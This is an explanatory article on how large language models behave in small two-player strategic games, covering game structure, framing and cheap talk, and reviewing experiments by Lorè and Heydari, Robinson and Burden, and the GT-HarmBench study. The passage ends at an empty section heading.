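# How large language models play strategic games: the effects of game structure, framing and communication

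## Games, framings and cheap talk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Its smallest games have two players with two actions each, and economists and psychologists have used them since the 1950s to study when people help or exploit one another. Around 2023, researchers began to put large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, into the same games. Some hoped to use the models as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Others wanted to know how models behave when they act on someone's behalf and meet other models doing the same. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys early studies in which researchers turned payoff tables into ordinary sentences. Models such as GPT-4 often failed to pick the best action, even in these small two-player games.

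The experiments vary the payoffs, the wording used to describe the game to the model, and whether the players can send each other messages before they act. Each of these has a theory behind it, with a prediction that a model's behavior may or may not match.

### Four games from four numbers

A game's structure consists of its players, their actions and the payoffs for each combination of actions. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, used four games in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, either to cooperate (the action that is best for both if both take it) or to defect (the action that may gain at the other's expense). Each player gets R, the reward, when both cooperate and P, the punishment, when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The games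 differ only in how these four payoffs are ranked, and the paper creates all four by assigning the numbers 10, 5, 3 and 2 to them in different orders.

| Game | Order of payoffs | R | T | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Snowdrift, or Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Harmony, or Prisoner's Delight | R > T > S > P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

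Two comparisons distinguish the games: whether defecting earns more than cooperating against a cooperator (T against R), and whether it does against a defector (P against S). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more in both cases, 10 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 3 rather than 2 against a defector. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. If both players defect, each earns 3, although mutual cooperation would have given each of them 5. Mutual defection is nevertheless the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.

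Harmony reverses both answers. Cooperating earns 10 rather than 5 against a cooperator and 3 rather than 2 against a defector, so cooperation dominates and no dilemma remains. (The order of T and S in Harmony is a matter of taste. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, put S above T, and cooperation still dominates, because the argument needs only R above T and S above P.)

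The other two games have no dominant action. In Snowdrift each player does best to do the opposite of the other, which gives two equilibria in which one cooperates and one defects. In the Stag Hunt each does best to match the other, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria, and the first pays everybody more. Each game also has a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. To find it, let *p* be the probability that the partner cooperates and look for the value at which a player is indifferent between the two actions. In Snowdrift:

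- cooperating earns 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 2*p*
- defecting earns 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

The two payoffs are equal when 6*p* = 1, so each player cooperates with probability 1/6. In the Stag Hunt the two expressions are swapped, so cooperating earns 2 + 8*p* and defecting earns 3 + 2*p*, and the probability of cooperating is again 1/6.

Both games have a mixed equilibrium in which players cooperate with probability 1/6, but the best responses to a partner's likely behavior are opposite. A player who thinks the partner is more than 1/6 likely to cooperate, such as one who has no idea and guesses fifty-fifty, should defect in Snowdrift and cooperate in the Stag Hunt. This difference matters when Lorè and Heydari measure the models against the mixed equilibrium. A model that always cooperates in the Stag Hunt is far from 1/6 but may still be playing an equilibrium, the best one available.

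### When the same players meet again

Players who meet only once cannot reward or retaliate against each other. If they meet repeatedly, each can base an action on what the other did before, which makes the best choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma much less clear.

Suppose both players know the game ends after ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither player's choice can affect later play, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Economists call this backward induction. *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games*, a textbook chapter, explains how it applies to this game and adds that real people tend to cooperate more than it implies when they are unsure of the other player's inclinations.

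Backward induction requires a last round that the players can foresee, so it does not apply if each round is followed by another with probability δ. In such a game, a partner who plays "grim trigger" cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Against this partner, with Lorè and Heydari's payoffs, steady cooperation earns 5 a round, for an expected total of 5/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 10 and then 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 10 + 3δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least 5/7, or about 0.71. The general formula for this threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The threshold was 0.5 in *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against a robot that they knew followed grim trigger.

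Above the threshold, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium. So are two players who defect in every round, since neither can do better against a partner who always defects. *Predicting Human Cooperation* points out that theory gives little help in choosing among these and the many other equilibria. Behavior also depends heavily on when players expect the game to end. *The possibility of co-operation*, a chapter from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, cites a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which people cooperated more when they had reason to expect further rounds. Even when that expectation was strong enough to support cooperation, most of their first moves were defections.

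Experiments with language models also leave the length of a repeated game unclear. Lorè and colleagues, for example, run ten rounds without telling the models how many there will be or how likely another round is. These instructions fit both an endless game and one that is about to stop, and the best strategy differs between the two.

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for repeated games that serves as a reference point throughout the field. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did in the round before, so it punishes a defection once and forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again. It was the most robust entry in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Two tit-for-tat players who both open with cooperation keep cooperating. If one of them opens with a defection instead, they take turns defecting for ever. Lorè and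 colleagues observe that two such players cannot alternate in step, with both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next.

Two players who take turns defecting while the other cooperates can earn more than two who always cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2, taking turns gives each player an average of (10 + 2)/2 = 6 a round, compared with 5 for steady mutual cooperation. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Lorè and colleagues use, taking turns gives 2.5, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

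### The same game under another name

Framing is the wording and story used to present a game, which can vary while the payoffs stay the same. It should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. A Prisoner's Dilemma between two heads of state has the same four payoffs as one between two friends, and defection dominates in both. Lorè and Heydari judge the models they test by this standard, under which games with the same incentives should produce the same behaviour.

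The standard is strict in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Harmony, where the best action does not depend on what the partner does. It is looser in the other two games. A Stag Hunt player who reads that the partner is an old friend may reasonably think cooperation is more likely, and if that estimate rises from below 1/6 to above it, the best reply changes too. So a framing effect is weaker evidence of muddled strategy in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

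People do not meet the standard either. In the best-known demonstration, *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), students played the same Prisoner's Dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. According to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), students in the Community Game were twice as likely to cooperate. A student's earlier reputation as a "cooperator" or "defector" made no apparent difference.

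Researchers still disagree about why a name has such a strong effect. It might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect their partners to cooperate. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* reports that the label in the 2004 experiment also appeared to change what players believed about their partners. *Investigating Dishonesty* adds that the effect disappears when the players move one after the other. Beliefs about a partner should be irrelevant in a Prisoner's Dilemma, except to people who would rather match a cooperator than exploit one. Such people are in effect playing a Stag Hunt, even though the stated payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

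A friendly name does not always raise contributions. Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), in *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, studied games in which one player contributes first and others follow. Contributions were lowest when the Community name was paired with the plain role names "first mover" and "second mover". An earlier version, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), reported higher contributions under the Wall Street name, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for the players' beliefs.

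Experimenters can also rename the actions without changing the game's title. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) labelled the buttons "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some participants and "A" and "B" for others. The moral labels made participants more willing to pay to punish a defector, but increased cooperation only when participants could be punished themselves. Mieth and colleagues also reviewed earlier work and found that moral labels mostly increase cooperation, though some studies found no effect and at least one found the reverse. In that early study, people cooperated less when the buttons read "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labelled with letters, perhaps because the words made the incentives easier to understand. A language model whose play changes with the framing therefore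 differs from the theoretical player who considers only payoffs, but not obviously from people.

### Why talk might be empty, and when it informs

Cheap talk means messages that don't bind the players or change the payoffs. The standard theoretical references are Crawford and Sobel (1982) and Farrell and Rabin (1996), and Lorè and colleagues draw two results from them. First, there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. The receiver ignores the messages because they are unrelated to the sender's plans, and the sender has no reason to make them informative because the receiver ignores them. Second, messages can be informative when the players' interests are sufficiently aligned.

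The four games show what alignment means. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who writes "I will cooperate" benefits if her partner cooperates, whatever she plans to do herself: she gets 10 points rather than 3 if she defects, and 5 rather than 2 if she keeps her word. Honest and dishonest players would therefore send the same message, so the partner cannot use it to tell them apart. Believing the message would not change the partner's best choice either, because defection is the best reply to cooperation as well as to defection.

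In the Stag Hunt, the sender has more reason to keep a promise to cooperate. If the partner believes it and cooperates, the sender earns 10 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, so talk can move two players to the better equilibrium. The promise still isn't credible evidence of the sender's intentions, because a cautious player who means to defect earns 5 points rather than 3 if the partner cooperates, and so has good reason to make the same promise.

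Snowdrift is an intermediate case. Players could use messages to agree on who defects and who cooperates, and neither would then gain by breaking the agreement. But the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 3, so both may announce that they intend to defect, and neither may give way. In Harmony, players don't need messages to coordinate, because each does best by cooperating whatever the other does.

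Repetition makes messages matter a little more, because before round four begins, a partner can compare a promise made in round three with the action that followed. Human players also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. For a language model, a message is extra text in the prompt, and any extra text can shift the probabilities of the next word, whether or not it conveys an intention. Lorè and colleagues treat it as an open experimental question whether a message informs the partner or merely makes one of the two actions persistently more likely.

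### How a language model is made to play

A language model receives text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make it play a game, an experimenter describes the situation in writing and treats the model's continuation as its move. Lorè and Heydari used the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, to set the story and the model's role. For example, the model might be the chief executive of a firm who is about to meet a counterpart and wants to earn as many points as possible. They used the user prompt, which normally holds a person's question, to list the four payoff combinations, then ask the model to think step by step and answer with exactly one letter, C or D.

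Those two requests conflict. The models of that time did their visible reasoning in the text they wrote, and a one-letter answer leaves no room for it. Such an experiment therefore measures something closer to a first reaction than to a considered decision.

Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its output. At temperature 0 it takes the most likely token. Suppose a model gives 70% of its probability to C (cooperate) and 30% to D (defect). At temperature 0 it cooperates in every run and looks consistent. At temperature 1 it cooperates in 70% of runs, and at 0.8, the value used by both Lorè and Heydari and Lorè and colleagues, in about 74%. Lorè and Heydari chose 0.8 partly because it resembled the default in consumer products and partly because a player must be able to vary its action to play a mixed equilibrium. They ran each combination of game and story 300 times per model and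 counted how often it cooperated. A rate near 1/6 in Snowdrift would match the equilibrium, but it would not show that the model had worked anything out, because the randomness comes from sampling and a different temperature would have produced a different rate.

A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so in a repeated game the program running the experiment has to paste the history into each new prompt. In the design of Lorè and colleagues, the system prompt contains the story, the actions and the payoff table, but not the game's usual name. Each round's prompt lists the earlier actions and payoffs and asks for A or B, where A stands for cooperation. When messages are allowed, each model first writes one sentence. The program reveals the sentences only after both are written, so neither model can tailor its message to the other's. A dyad, the basic unit of the later experiments,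 is one pair of agents playing a complete repeated game.

### Stability, cooperation and payoff

The record of a repeated game shows three separate things about an agent's behaviour: whether it is stable, meaning that the agent keeps to the same action from round to round, whether it is cooperative, and whether it earns a high payoff. The usual measure of stability is the switching rate, the share of pairs of adjacent rounds in which the agent changes its action. With the payoff values of Lorè and colleagues (5, 3, 1 and 0), the results for a few simple patterns over ten rounds are as follows.

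| What the two agents do | Switching rate | Rounds in which each cooperates | Points per round, Prisoner's Dilemma | Points per round, Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 0 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Both always defect | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Both alternate in step | 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both alternate out of step | 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 3 |

Permanent mutual defection is as stable as permanent mutual cooperation but earns far less. In Snowdrift, two agents who take turns cooperating change their moves every round, yet do as well as two steady cooperators. An agent's payoff also depends on the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent who always cooperates with a constant defector is completely stable and cooperative but earns nothing.

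A lower switching rate is not necessarily better. An agent that stops cooperating after its partner defects has switched for a good reason. An agent that alternates every round has a switching rate of 1, but an observer can predict its next move after watching three or four rounds.

Trajectory RMSE, an alternative to the switching rate, can miss changes in individual agents' behaviour because it uses their average. It measures how far the average cooperation rate of many agents in each round deviates from a smoothed curve. If a hundred agents all alternate between cooperation and defection, with fifty starting on each, the average stays at 50% and the trajectory RMSE is zero, even though every agent changes its action every round.

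## Four games in five social settings

Before researchers followed models over many rounds, they studied single choices. In 2023 Lorè and Heydari combined the four games with five social settings, which gives 20 cells, and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2. They ran LLaMa-2 on their university's own computers. They collected 300 answers per cell from each model, or 6,000 per model, at a temperature of 0.8. They did not match each choice to a partner's, so the experiment measures how often a model cooperates, but not how stable its behaviour is or how many points it would earn.

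One text described each setting. All five texts stated that the two sides would meet only once and could not communicate beforehand, and each gave the player a goal, measured in points:

- **Diplomacy:** a delegate meets a counterpart from another nation and wants economic gains or geopolitical advantages.
- **Business:** the head of a firm meets the head of another and wants the largest profit.
- **Environment:** the heads of two leading companies each choose an environmental policy and want what is best for their company's interests and public image.
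- **Team:** two colleagues who barely know each other each choose a project and want to improve their own chances of promotion.
- **Friends:** two friends each choose a code of conduct and want what is best for the friendship and fits their personal values.

A second text listed the payoffs of the game, in the same words for every setting.

### What the three models chose

Lorè and Heydari published the cooperation rates as bar charts. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) estimates counts out of 300 from the bars for business and friends. The table below gives these rates, with business first. Its second column shows how many points a player gains on average by cooperating instead of defecting when the partner is equally likely to do either.

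| Game | Gain from cooperating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −3 | 9% → 32% | 0% → 99% | 3% → 91% |
| Snowdrift | −2 | 13% → 34% | 0% → 99% | 14% → 93% |
| Stag Hunt | +2 | 17% → 34% | 82% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Harmony | +3 | 19% → 43% | 100% → 100% | 86% → 100% |

GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Harmony, where cooperation dominates. Lorè and Heydari raise the possibility of spite, meaning a preference for the other player's losses. Defecting on a cooperator in Harmony costs the defector 5 points and the partner 7. But the actions had the labels C and D in every prompt, and the researchers never swapped them, so a model that simply favoured the letter D would have produced the same result. (Later experimenters varied the action names to look for such effects.)

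GPT-3.5 also shows how a model can match an equilibrium by accident. In the business Stag Hunt it cooperated in about 50 of 300 runs, which matches the mixed equilibrium's rate of 1/6. In Harmony, where the equilibrium is to cooperate every time, it cooperated in only 57 of 300. A model that defects most of the time in every game will come close to equilibrium in the two games where the equilibrium cooperation rate is 1/6.

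GPT-4 made nearly the same choice every time in a given game and setting. Outside the friends setting, it mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, where cooperating against a cooperator earns more than defecting (R above T), and mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, where it earns less. GPT-4 cooperated slightly less in the Stag Hunt than in Harmony in the business and diplomacy settings, and slightly more in Snowdrift than in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the environment setting.

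LLaMa-2's cooperation rates generally fell into more distinct levels than GPT-4's. In the business, diplomacy and team settings, they differed significantly between all four games and were lowest in the Prisoner's Dilemma and highest in Harmony. In the environment setting, the rates for the Stag Hunt and Harmony did not differ significantly. In the friends setting, there was no significant difference within that pair or between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, which left the same two groups of games as for GPT-4.

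Each comparison tests whether two cooperation rates differ by more than chance would explain. With 300 answers per cell, a gap of about eight percentage points is statistically significant when the rates are near 50%. Comparing six pairs of games in each of five settings gives thirty tests per model, of which one or two would reach the usual 5% level by chance alone. Such false positives hardly matter for GPT-4, whose two groups differed by at least 80 points in the business setting, but they do matter for GPT-3.5, because few pairs of games differed and some of those differences were barely significant.

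### How much the game and the setting each explain

To compare the two influences, Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, the journal version of the same experiment, used dominance analysis. This method divides the explanatory power of a statistical model among its variables. It works as follows:

1. Treat each of the 6,000 choices as a data point, with nine yes-or-no variables that record which of the four games and which of the five settings applied.
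2. Fit a logit regression, which estimates the probability of cooperation from the variables, and note its R², a measure of fit on which 0 means that the variables explain nothing and 1 that they explain everything.
3. Repeat this for every possible subset of the variables. With nine variables there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 subsets that contain at least one.
4. For each variable, calculate how much R² rises when it joins a subset that lacked it. Average these gains over subsets of the same size, then average the results over all sizes.

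Suppose the model has only two variables, X and Y. X alone gives an R² of 0.30, Y alone gives 0.20, and together they give 0.40 because they partly overlap. X adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.20 when it joins Y, so its score is the average, 0.25. Y adds 0.20 and 0.10, so its score is 0.15. The scores sum to 0.40, the fit of the full model. A stricter criterion, complete dominance, requires X to add more than Y to every subset that contains neither, but Lorè and Heydari note that this rarely happens with real data.

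The table gives the scores from the 2023 paper. Where a row covers two games, the lower score comes first.

| Variable | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony | 0.0027, 0.0030 | 0.160, 0.186 | 0.081, 0.088 |
| Snowdrift and Stag Hunt | 0.0020, 0.0024 | 0.142, 0.143 | 0.028, 0.028 |
| Friends | 0.0156 | 0.161 | 0.091 |
| Each of the other four settings | 0.0032 to 0.0080 | 0.015 to 0.032 | 0.023 to 0.047 |
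| Sum of all nine | 0.051 | 0.877 | 0.457 |

For GPT-3.5, every setting scores higher than every game, and the average setting scores about three times as high as the average game. Lorè and Heydari conclude that this model follows the setting more than the payoffs. *Framing the Game* (2025) repeats the finding that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to context. But game and setting together account for only about 0.05 of a possible 1 (bottom row), so GPT-3.5 responded weakly to the setting and even more weakly to the game. The move from business to friends raised its cooperation by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 54 for GPT-4 and 56 for LLaMa-2.

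In GPT-4 the order reverses, with the average game scoring 0.158 and the average setting 0.049. The friends setting accounts for most of the settings' share. These scores do not show which games a setting affected. The friends text raised GPT-4's cooperation by 99 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift but did not raise it in Harmony, where GPT-4 already cooperated every time.

The result for LLaMa-2 is less certain. Lorè and Heydari conclude that the game mattered more than the setting, because the average score is 0.056 for games and 0.046 for settings. But there are five settings and only four games, and adding the scores instead of averaging them reverses the order, with 0.232 for the settings and 0.225 for the games. It is safer to call the two about equal. By either calculation, the setting mattered more relative to the game for LLaMa-2 than for GPT-4.

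### Two groups or four games

Lorè and Heydari think LLaMa-2, whose rates vary by degree across the games, distinguishes between them more finely than GPT-4, which treats them as two groups. They expect a perfectly rational player to treat all four games differently.

That expectation may be wrong. GPT-4's choices in its two groups are the best replies to any partner who cooperates with a probability above 1/6. This policy's weakness would appear only if two such players met in Snowdrift, where both would defect and earn 2 points each, the worst joint result in the game.

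Lorè and Heydari suggest that LLaMa-2's cooperation rates may have been graded because the model recognised that a player can justify either action in Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, and so played both. They also give the main objection, that LLaMa-2 sometimes cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defected in Harmony, although only one action is justifiable in each of those games.

A noisy response to the payoffs would explain all four rates at once. In the business setting LLaMa-2 cooperated 3%, 14%, 57% and 86% of the time, in the same order as the gains from cooperating of −3, −2, +2 and +3. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a standard formula for behaviour of this kind, though they report no estimates from it:

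Probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λΔ))

Here Δ is the expected gain from cooperating, rescaled so that games are comparable, and λ measures how sharply the player responds to that gain. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and at high values it almost always takes the better action. A player with a high λ would behave much like GPT-4, and one with a lower λ would behave more like LLaMa-2. LLaMa-2's noisier choices would then be enough to explain why it separated the games more finely, without assuming that it understood them better.

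The experiment used only one set of payoffs, so it cannot show how GPT-4 arrived at its two groups. In all four games the largest payoff, 10, is either T or R. A player that simply chose the action with the largest possible payoff would defect in the first two games and cooperate in the others, without considering the partner. Other payoffs could distinguish this shortcut from a comparison of expected payoffs. In a Stag Hunt with R = 10, T = 9, P = 8 and S = 0, for example, the shortcut still leads to cooperation, but against a partner who cooperates half the time, cooperating earns 5 on average and defecting earns 8.5.

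### Why the friends setting stood out

Friends has the highest dominance score of any variable for GPT-3.5 and LLaMa-2 and the second highest for GPT-4. Its text also differs most from that of the other settings. In business, diplomacy and team, the player wants gains for itself or its own side. In friends, the player has to make the choice that will most benefit the friendship, and the other player shares this aim. The friends text ends with a request for the most harmonious outcome, but the payoff text that follows still includes a request for the highest possible score.

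A model that follows the first instruction has a good reason to cooperate. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma counts both friends' points equally, cooperating with a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect produces a combined 11 points on average, while defecting produces 9. The friends setting therefore changes the player's goal as well as the framing, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the extra cooperation came from the word "friend" and how much from the new goal.

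The environment setting partly tests whether the stated goal matters, because its goal includes the company's public image as well as its interests. LLaMa-2 had its second-highest cooperation rate in this setting, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma GPT-4 cooperated more there than in business, diplomacy or team. These results are consistent with an effect of the goal, but GPT-3.5 cooperated less in the environment setting than in diplomacy, where the goal was national advantage. Each setting had only one text, so no comparison can separate the effect of the goal from that of the rest of the wording. Running the same text 300 times gives a precise rate for that text, but another description of two friends might have produced a different rate.

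The 2023 paper describes GPT-4's behaviour among friends inconsistently. In the results, Lorè and Heydari write that the model always cooperates in this setting, whatever the game. Later they write that the setting never fully erases the model's preferences between games, even among friends. The reconstructed counts are 296, 297, 299 and 300 cooperative choices out of 300, which is very close to always cooperating. The 2024 article describes the result as a strong bias towards the cooperative action.

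### The reasons the models gave

In the main experiment, Lorè and Heydari told the models to leave out their reasoning and limited answers to 50 tokens for the OpenAI models and 8 for LLaMa-2. For a few combinations of game and setting, they dropped that instruction and asked each model to explain its choice. These explanations come from separate runs, and writing out an argument before answering can change a model's answer. Lorè and Heydari also warn against treating the stated reasons as an account of how the models decide.

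Some of the explanations contain plain errors. In the business version of Harmony, GPT-3.5 listed all four payoffs correctly and then chose to defect. It wrote that defecting was better even in the worst case because 2 points was more than the 3 points from cooperating. This error would produce the defection in Harmony that looked like spite, even without any aim of harming the partner. In Snowdrift, GPT-3.5 chose to cooperate and wrote that 5 points each was the best possible outcome for its firm, although it had just written that defecting on a cooperator earns 10.

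LLaMa-2 wrote in a more formal style, checking the best reply to each of the partner's actions, but it made mistakes. In one run of Harmony in the business setting, it gave the payoff for mutual cooperation as 3 points instead of 10 and chose to defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma among friends, it called 5 points the highest possible score, then mentioned a payoff of 10 points in the next step.

GPT-4 tended to label every game a Prisoner's Dilemma, including the Stag Hunt. In the business Stag Hunt, it wrote that defecting was the best choice for each firm individually, which is true of a Prisoner's Dilemma but not of this game. It still cooperated, on the grounds that both firms could see that mutual cooperation would give them 10 points each, which is a sound reason in a Stag Hunt. Lorè and Heydari suggest that the mislabelling may reflect how often the Prisoner's Dilemma appears in training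 text.

When the prompt framed the players as friends, GPT-4 gave an unusual reason for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A single meeting normally favours defection, but GPT-4 argued that it favoured cooperation because, with no later chance to adjust, the one choice would stand as a sign of trust between the friends. It also mentioned regret and shared values. Much of this came from the prompt, which mentioned shared values and said the event would happen only once. The explanation is consistent with GPT-4 having adopted the goal in the friends text and put it ahead of the instruction to maximise points.

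### A robustness score from the published rates

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the business and friends rates to measure how much a change of story alters play. For each model and game, they compare the two distributions of actions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. They convert this into a "strategic robustness" score, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap, as when a model always defects in one setting and always cooperates in the other.

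Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues' main results are a robustness score of 0.783 and a 30.7-percentage-point increase in cooperation from business to friends, both averaged over the three models and four games. The results are based on rates reconstructed from the 2024 article's charts, because Lorè and Heydari offer their data only on request and the new study involved no new play. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also shrank every effect by 30% before reporting it, as a deliberately cautious stress test rather than an estimate of the error in reading the charts. Without the reduction, the increase in cooperation is about 44 percentage points and robustness is about 0.69.

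The narrow 95% interval reported for the increase, 0.297 to 0.316, covers only the chance variation in the reconstructed counts. It does not account for errors in reading the bars, the choice of 30%, or changes in models since the tests, which used models that are now several generations old.

A high score can also be misleading. GPT-3.5 receives 0.967, far above LLaMa-2's 0.731 and GPT-4's 0.651, because it defected most of the time in both settings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its cooperation nearly quadrupled among friends, from 9% to 32%, yet its score for that game without the 30% reduction is still about 0.94. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues stress that robustness is not strategic skill, since a model can score well by ignoring the game. They also define robustness on the assumption that the two stories leave the payoffs unchanged. But the friends text gives the player a different goal,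 so some of the measured lack of robustness may come from a model following the prompt.

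## Realistic scenarios and abstract payoff tables

Lorè and Heydari had only one text for each setting. Later researchers had language models write hundreds of stories describing each kind of situation. But a generated story doesn't always describe the intended game.

### Six thousand versions of one dilemma

In *Framing the Game*, Isaac Robinson and John Burden used the same game throughout, a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and varied three features of the story around it. The stories covered ten topics, including sport, business and global politics in the 5th, 20th and 21st centuries. The two parties were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances, and the world was real or imaginary. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations, in batches of ten. Each new prompt included one-line summaries of the earlier stories and an instruction to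 write something different, because the model otherwise began to repeat characters and plots.

The writing model received the payoff table, with instructions to describe the outcomes in words. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan terms. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself then each played one character, with instructions to ignore any future consequences. They chose A or B at temperature 0 and justified the choice. Each model saw every story twice, with the labels A and B swapped the second time.

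GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases, Claude in about 55% and Llama in about 48%. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral parties in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama's cooperation rate ranged from 26% in sport to 75% in 21st-century global politics.

Robinson and Burden compared the three features using Cramér's V, which is 0 when a feature has no association with the choice and 1 when it determines the choice. Topic had the largest effect on Claude and Llama, and the relationship between the parties had the largest effect on GPT-4o. The type of world had the smallest effect. For a choice between two actions, V squared is the share of the variance in choices that a feature accounts for. Squaring the published averages gives rough estimates of this share. Topic accounts for about 7% of the variance for Llama, 4% for Claude and 3% for GPT-4o, and the relationship accounts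 for about 5% for GPT-4o and 1% for Llama.

These shares are small because they measure each feature's effect separately. GPT-4o cooperated equally often in real and imaginary worlds overall, but among allies in 5th-century politics it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in the imaginary one. A statistical model that could use such combinations did much better. Given the three features and the order of the options, it predicted 74% of Llama's choices, 71% of Claude's and 70% of GPT-4o's. Always guessing each model's more common choice would have been right 52%, 55% and 59% of the time, respectively. Measured by squared error, the statistical model's predictions account for between a fifth and a third of the variance.

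A second predictor used the full text of each story and did slightly better, reaching 82% for Llama. Part of this gain may be an artefact. Each story produced two answers, and a random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data, so the predictor may have been trained on many of the stories it was tested on.

Swapping the labels changed the decision in 15% of cases for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o, even though the story and the game stayed the same. The models usually cooperated less when cooperation was the second option.

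A more serious weakness is that some of the stories do not describe a Prisoner's Dilemma, including at least two of the nine printed in the paper. In one, the rulers of the Eastern Roman and Sassanid empires choose between building an army and investing in the economy. Both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest, so mutual defection leaves them no worse off than mutual cooperation. In another, the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a candidate in the American election. The story omits what a leader gains by staying neutral while the other endorses, so the temptation payoff is missing and the game could equally be a Stag Hunt. Robinson and Burden do not report checking the finished stories against the payoff table. Some of the differences between topics may therefore arise because the stories describe different games.

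### From a catalogue of AI risks to six games

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HarmBench*, used more games and checked their stories more closely. They started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to turn its entries into scenarios:

1. GPT-5.1 judged whether each risk depended on the choices of several actors and, if so, which of six games could represent it. This left 604 risks, with an average of three games each.
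2. For each pairing of a risk with a game, it wrote the situation from both players' points of view, in about 310 words each and without terms such as "payoff". It also recorded a number between −10 and 10 for each player in each outcome.
3. It scored the scenarios out of 10 for realism and for fit with the game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 out of 1,816 that scored at least 8 on both. (An earlier version of the paper used 2,009 scenarios.)

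The set contains 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken and 317 Stag Hunts. The other three types of game are Coordination, where the players only need to match; Battle of the Sexes, where they want to match but prefer different options; and No Conflict, where one action dominates, as in Harmony.

A script found that the recorded payoffs were in the right order in 1,530 scenarios, but it could not check whether the stories conveyed that order. Two members of the team therefore read 30 stories and named the game in each. They gave the same answer for 26, but this does not show how often they named the intended game.

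Fifteen models then acted as advisers and recommended an action. Each model answered for both players, in effect playing against a copy of itself, and Cobben and colleagues scored each pair of answers in two ways. Nash accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the pair is a Nash equilibrium without randomisation. Utilitarian accuracy is the share in which the pair gives the players the highest total payoff.

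In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection counts towards Nash accuracy and mutual cooperation counts towards utilitarian accuracy. If only one player defects, the outcome counts towards neither. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation counts towards both.

Nash accuracy is hard to interpret in Chicken, where an equilibrium requires one player to give way and the other not to. A model that gives both sides the same advice cannot produce an equilibrium, however good its analysis of the game. The average Nash accuracy of 13% on the Chicken stories is therefore a poor measure of strategic ability.

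Self-play also favors cooperative models, so high utilitarian accuracy in self-play is evidence that a model cooperates, not that it plays well against a mixed group of partners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, but the model's utilitarian accuracy in that game fell by 44 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues paired its answers with those of other models, many of which defected.

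### One scenario in several versions

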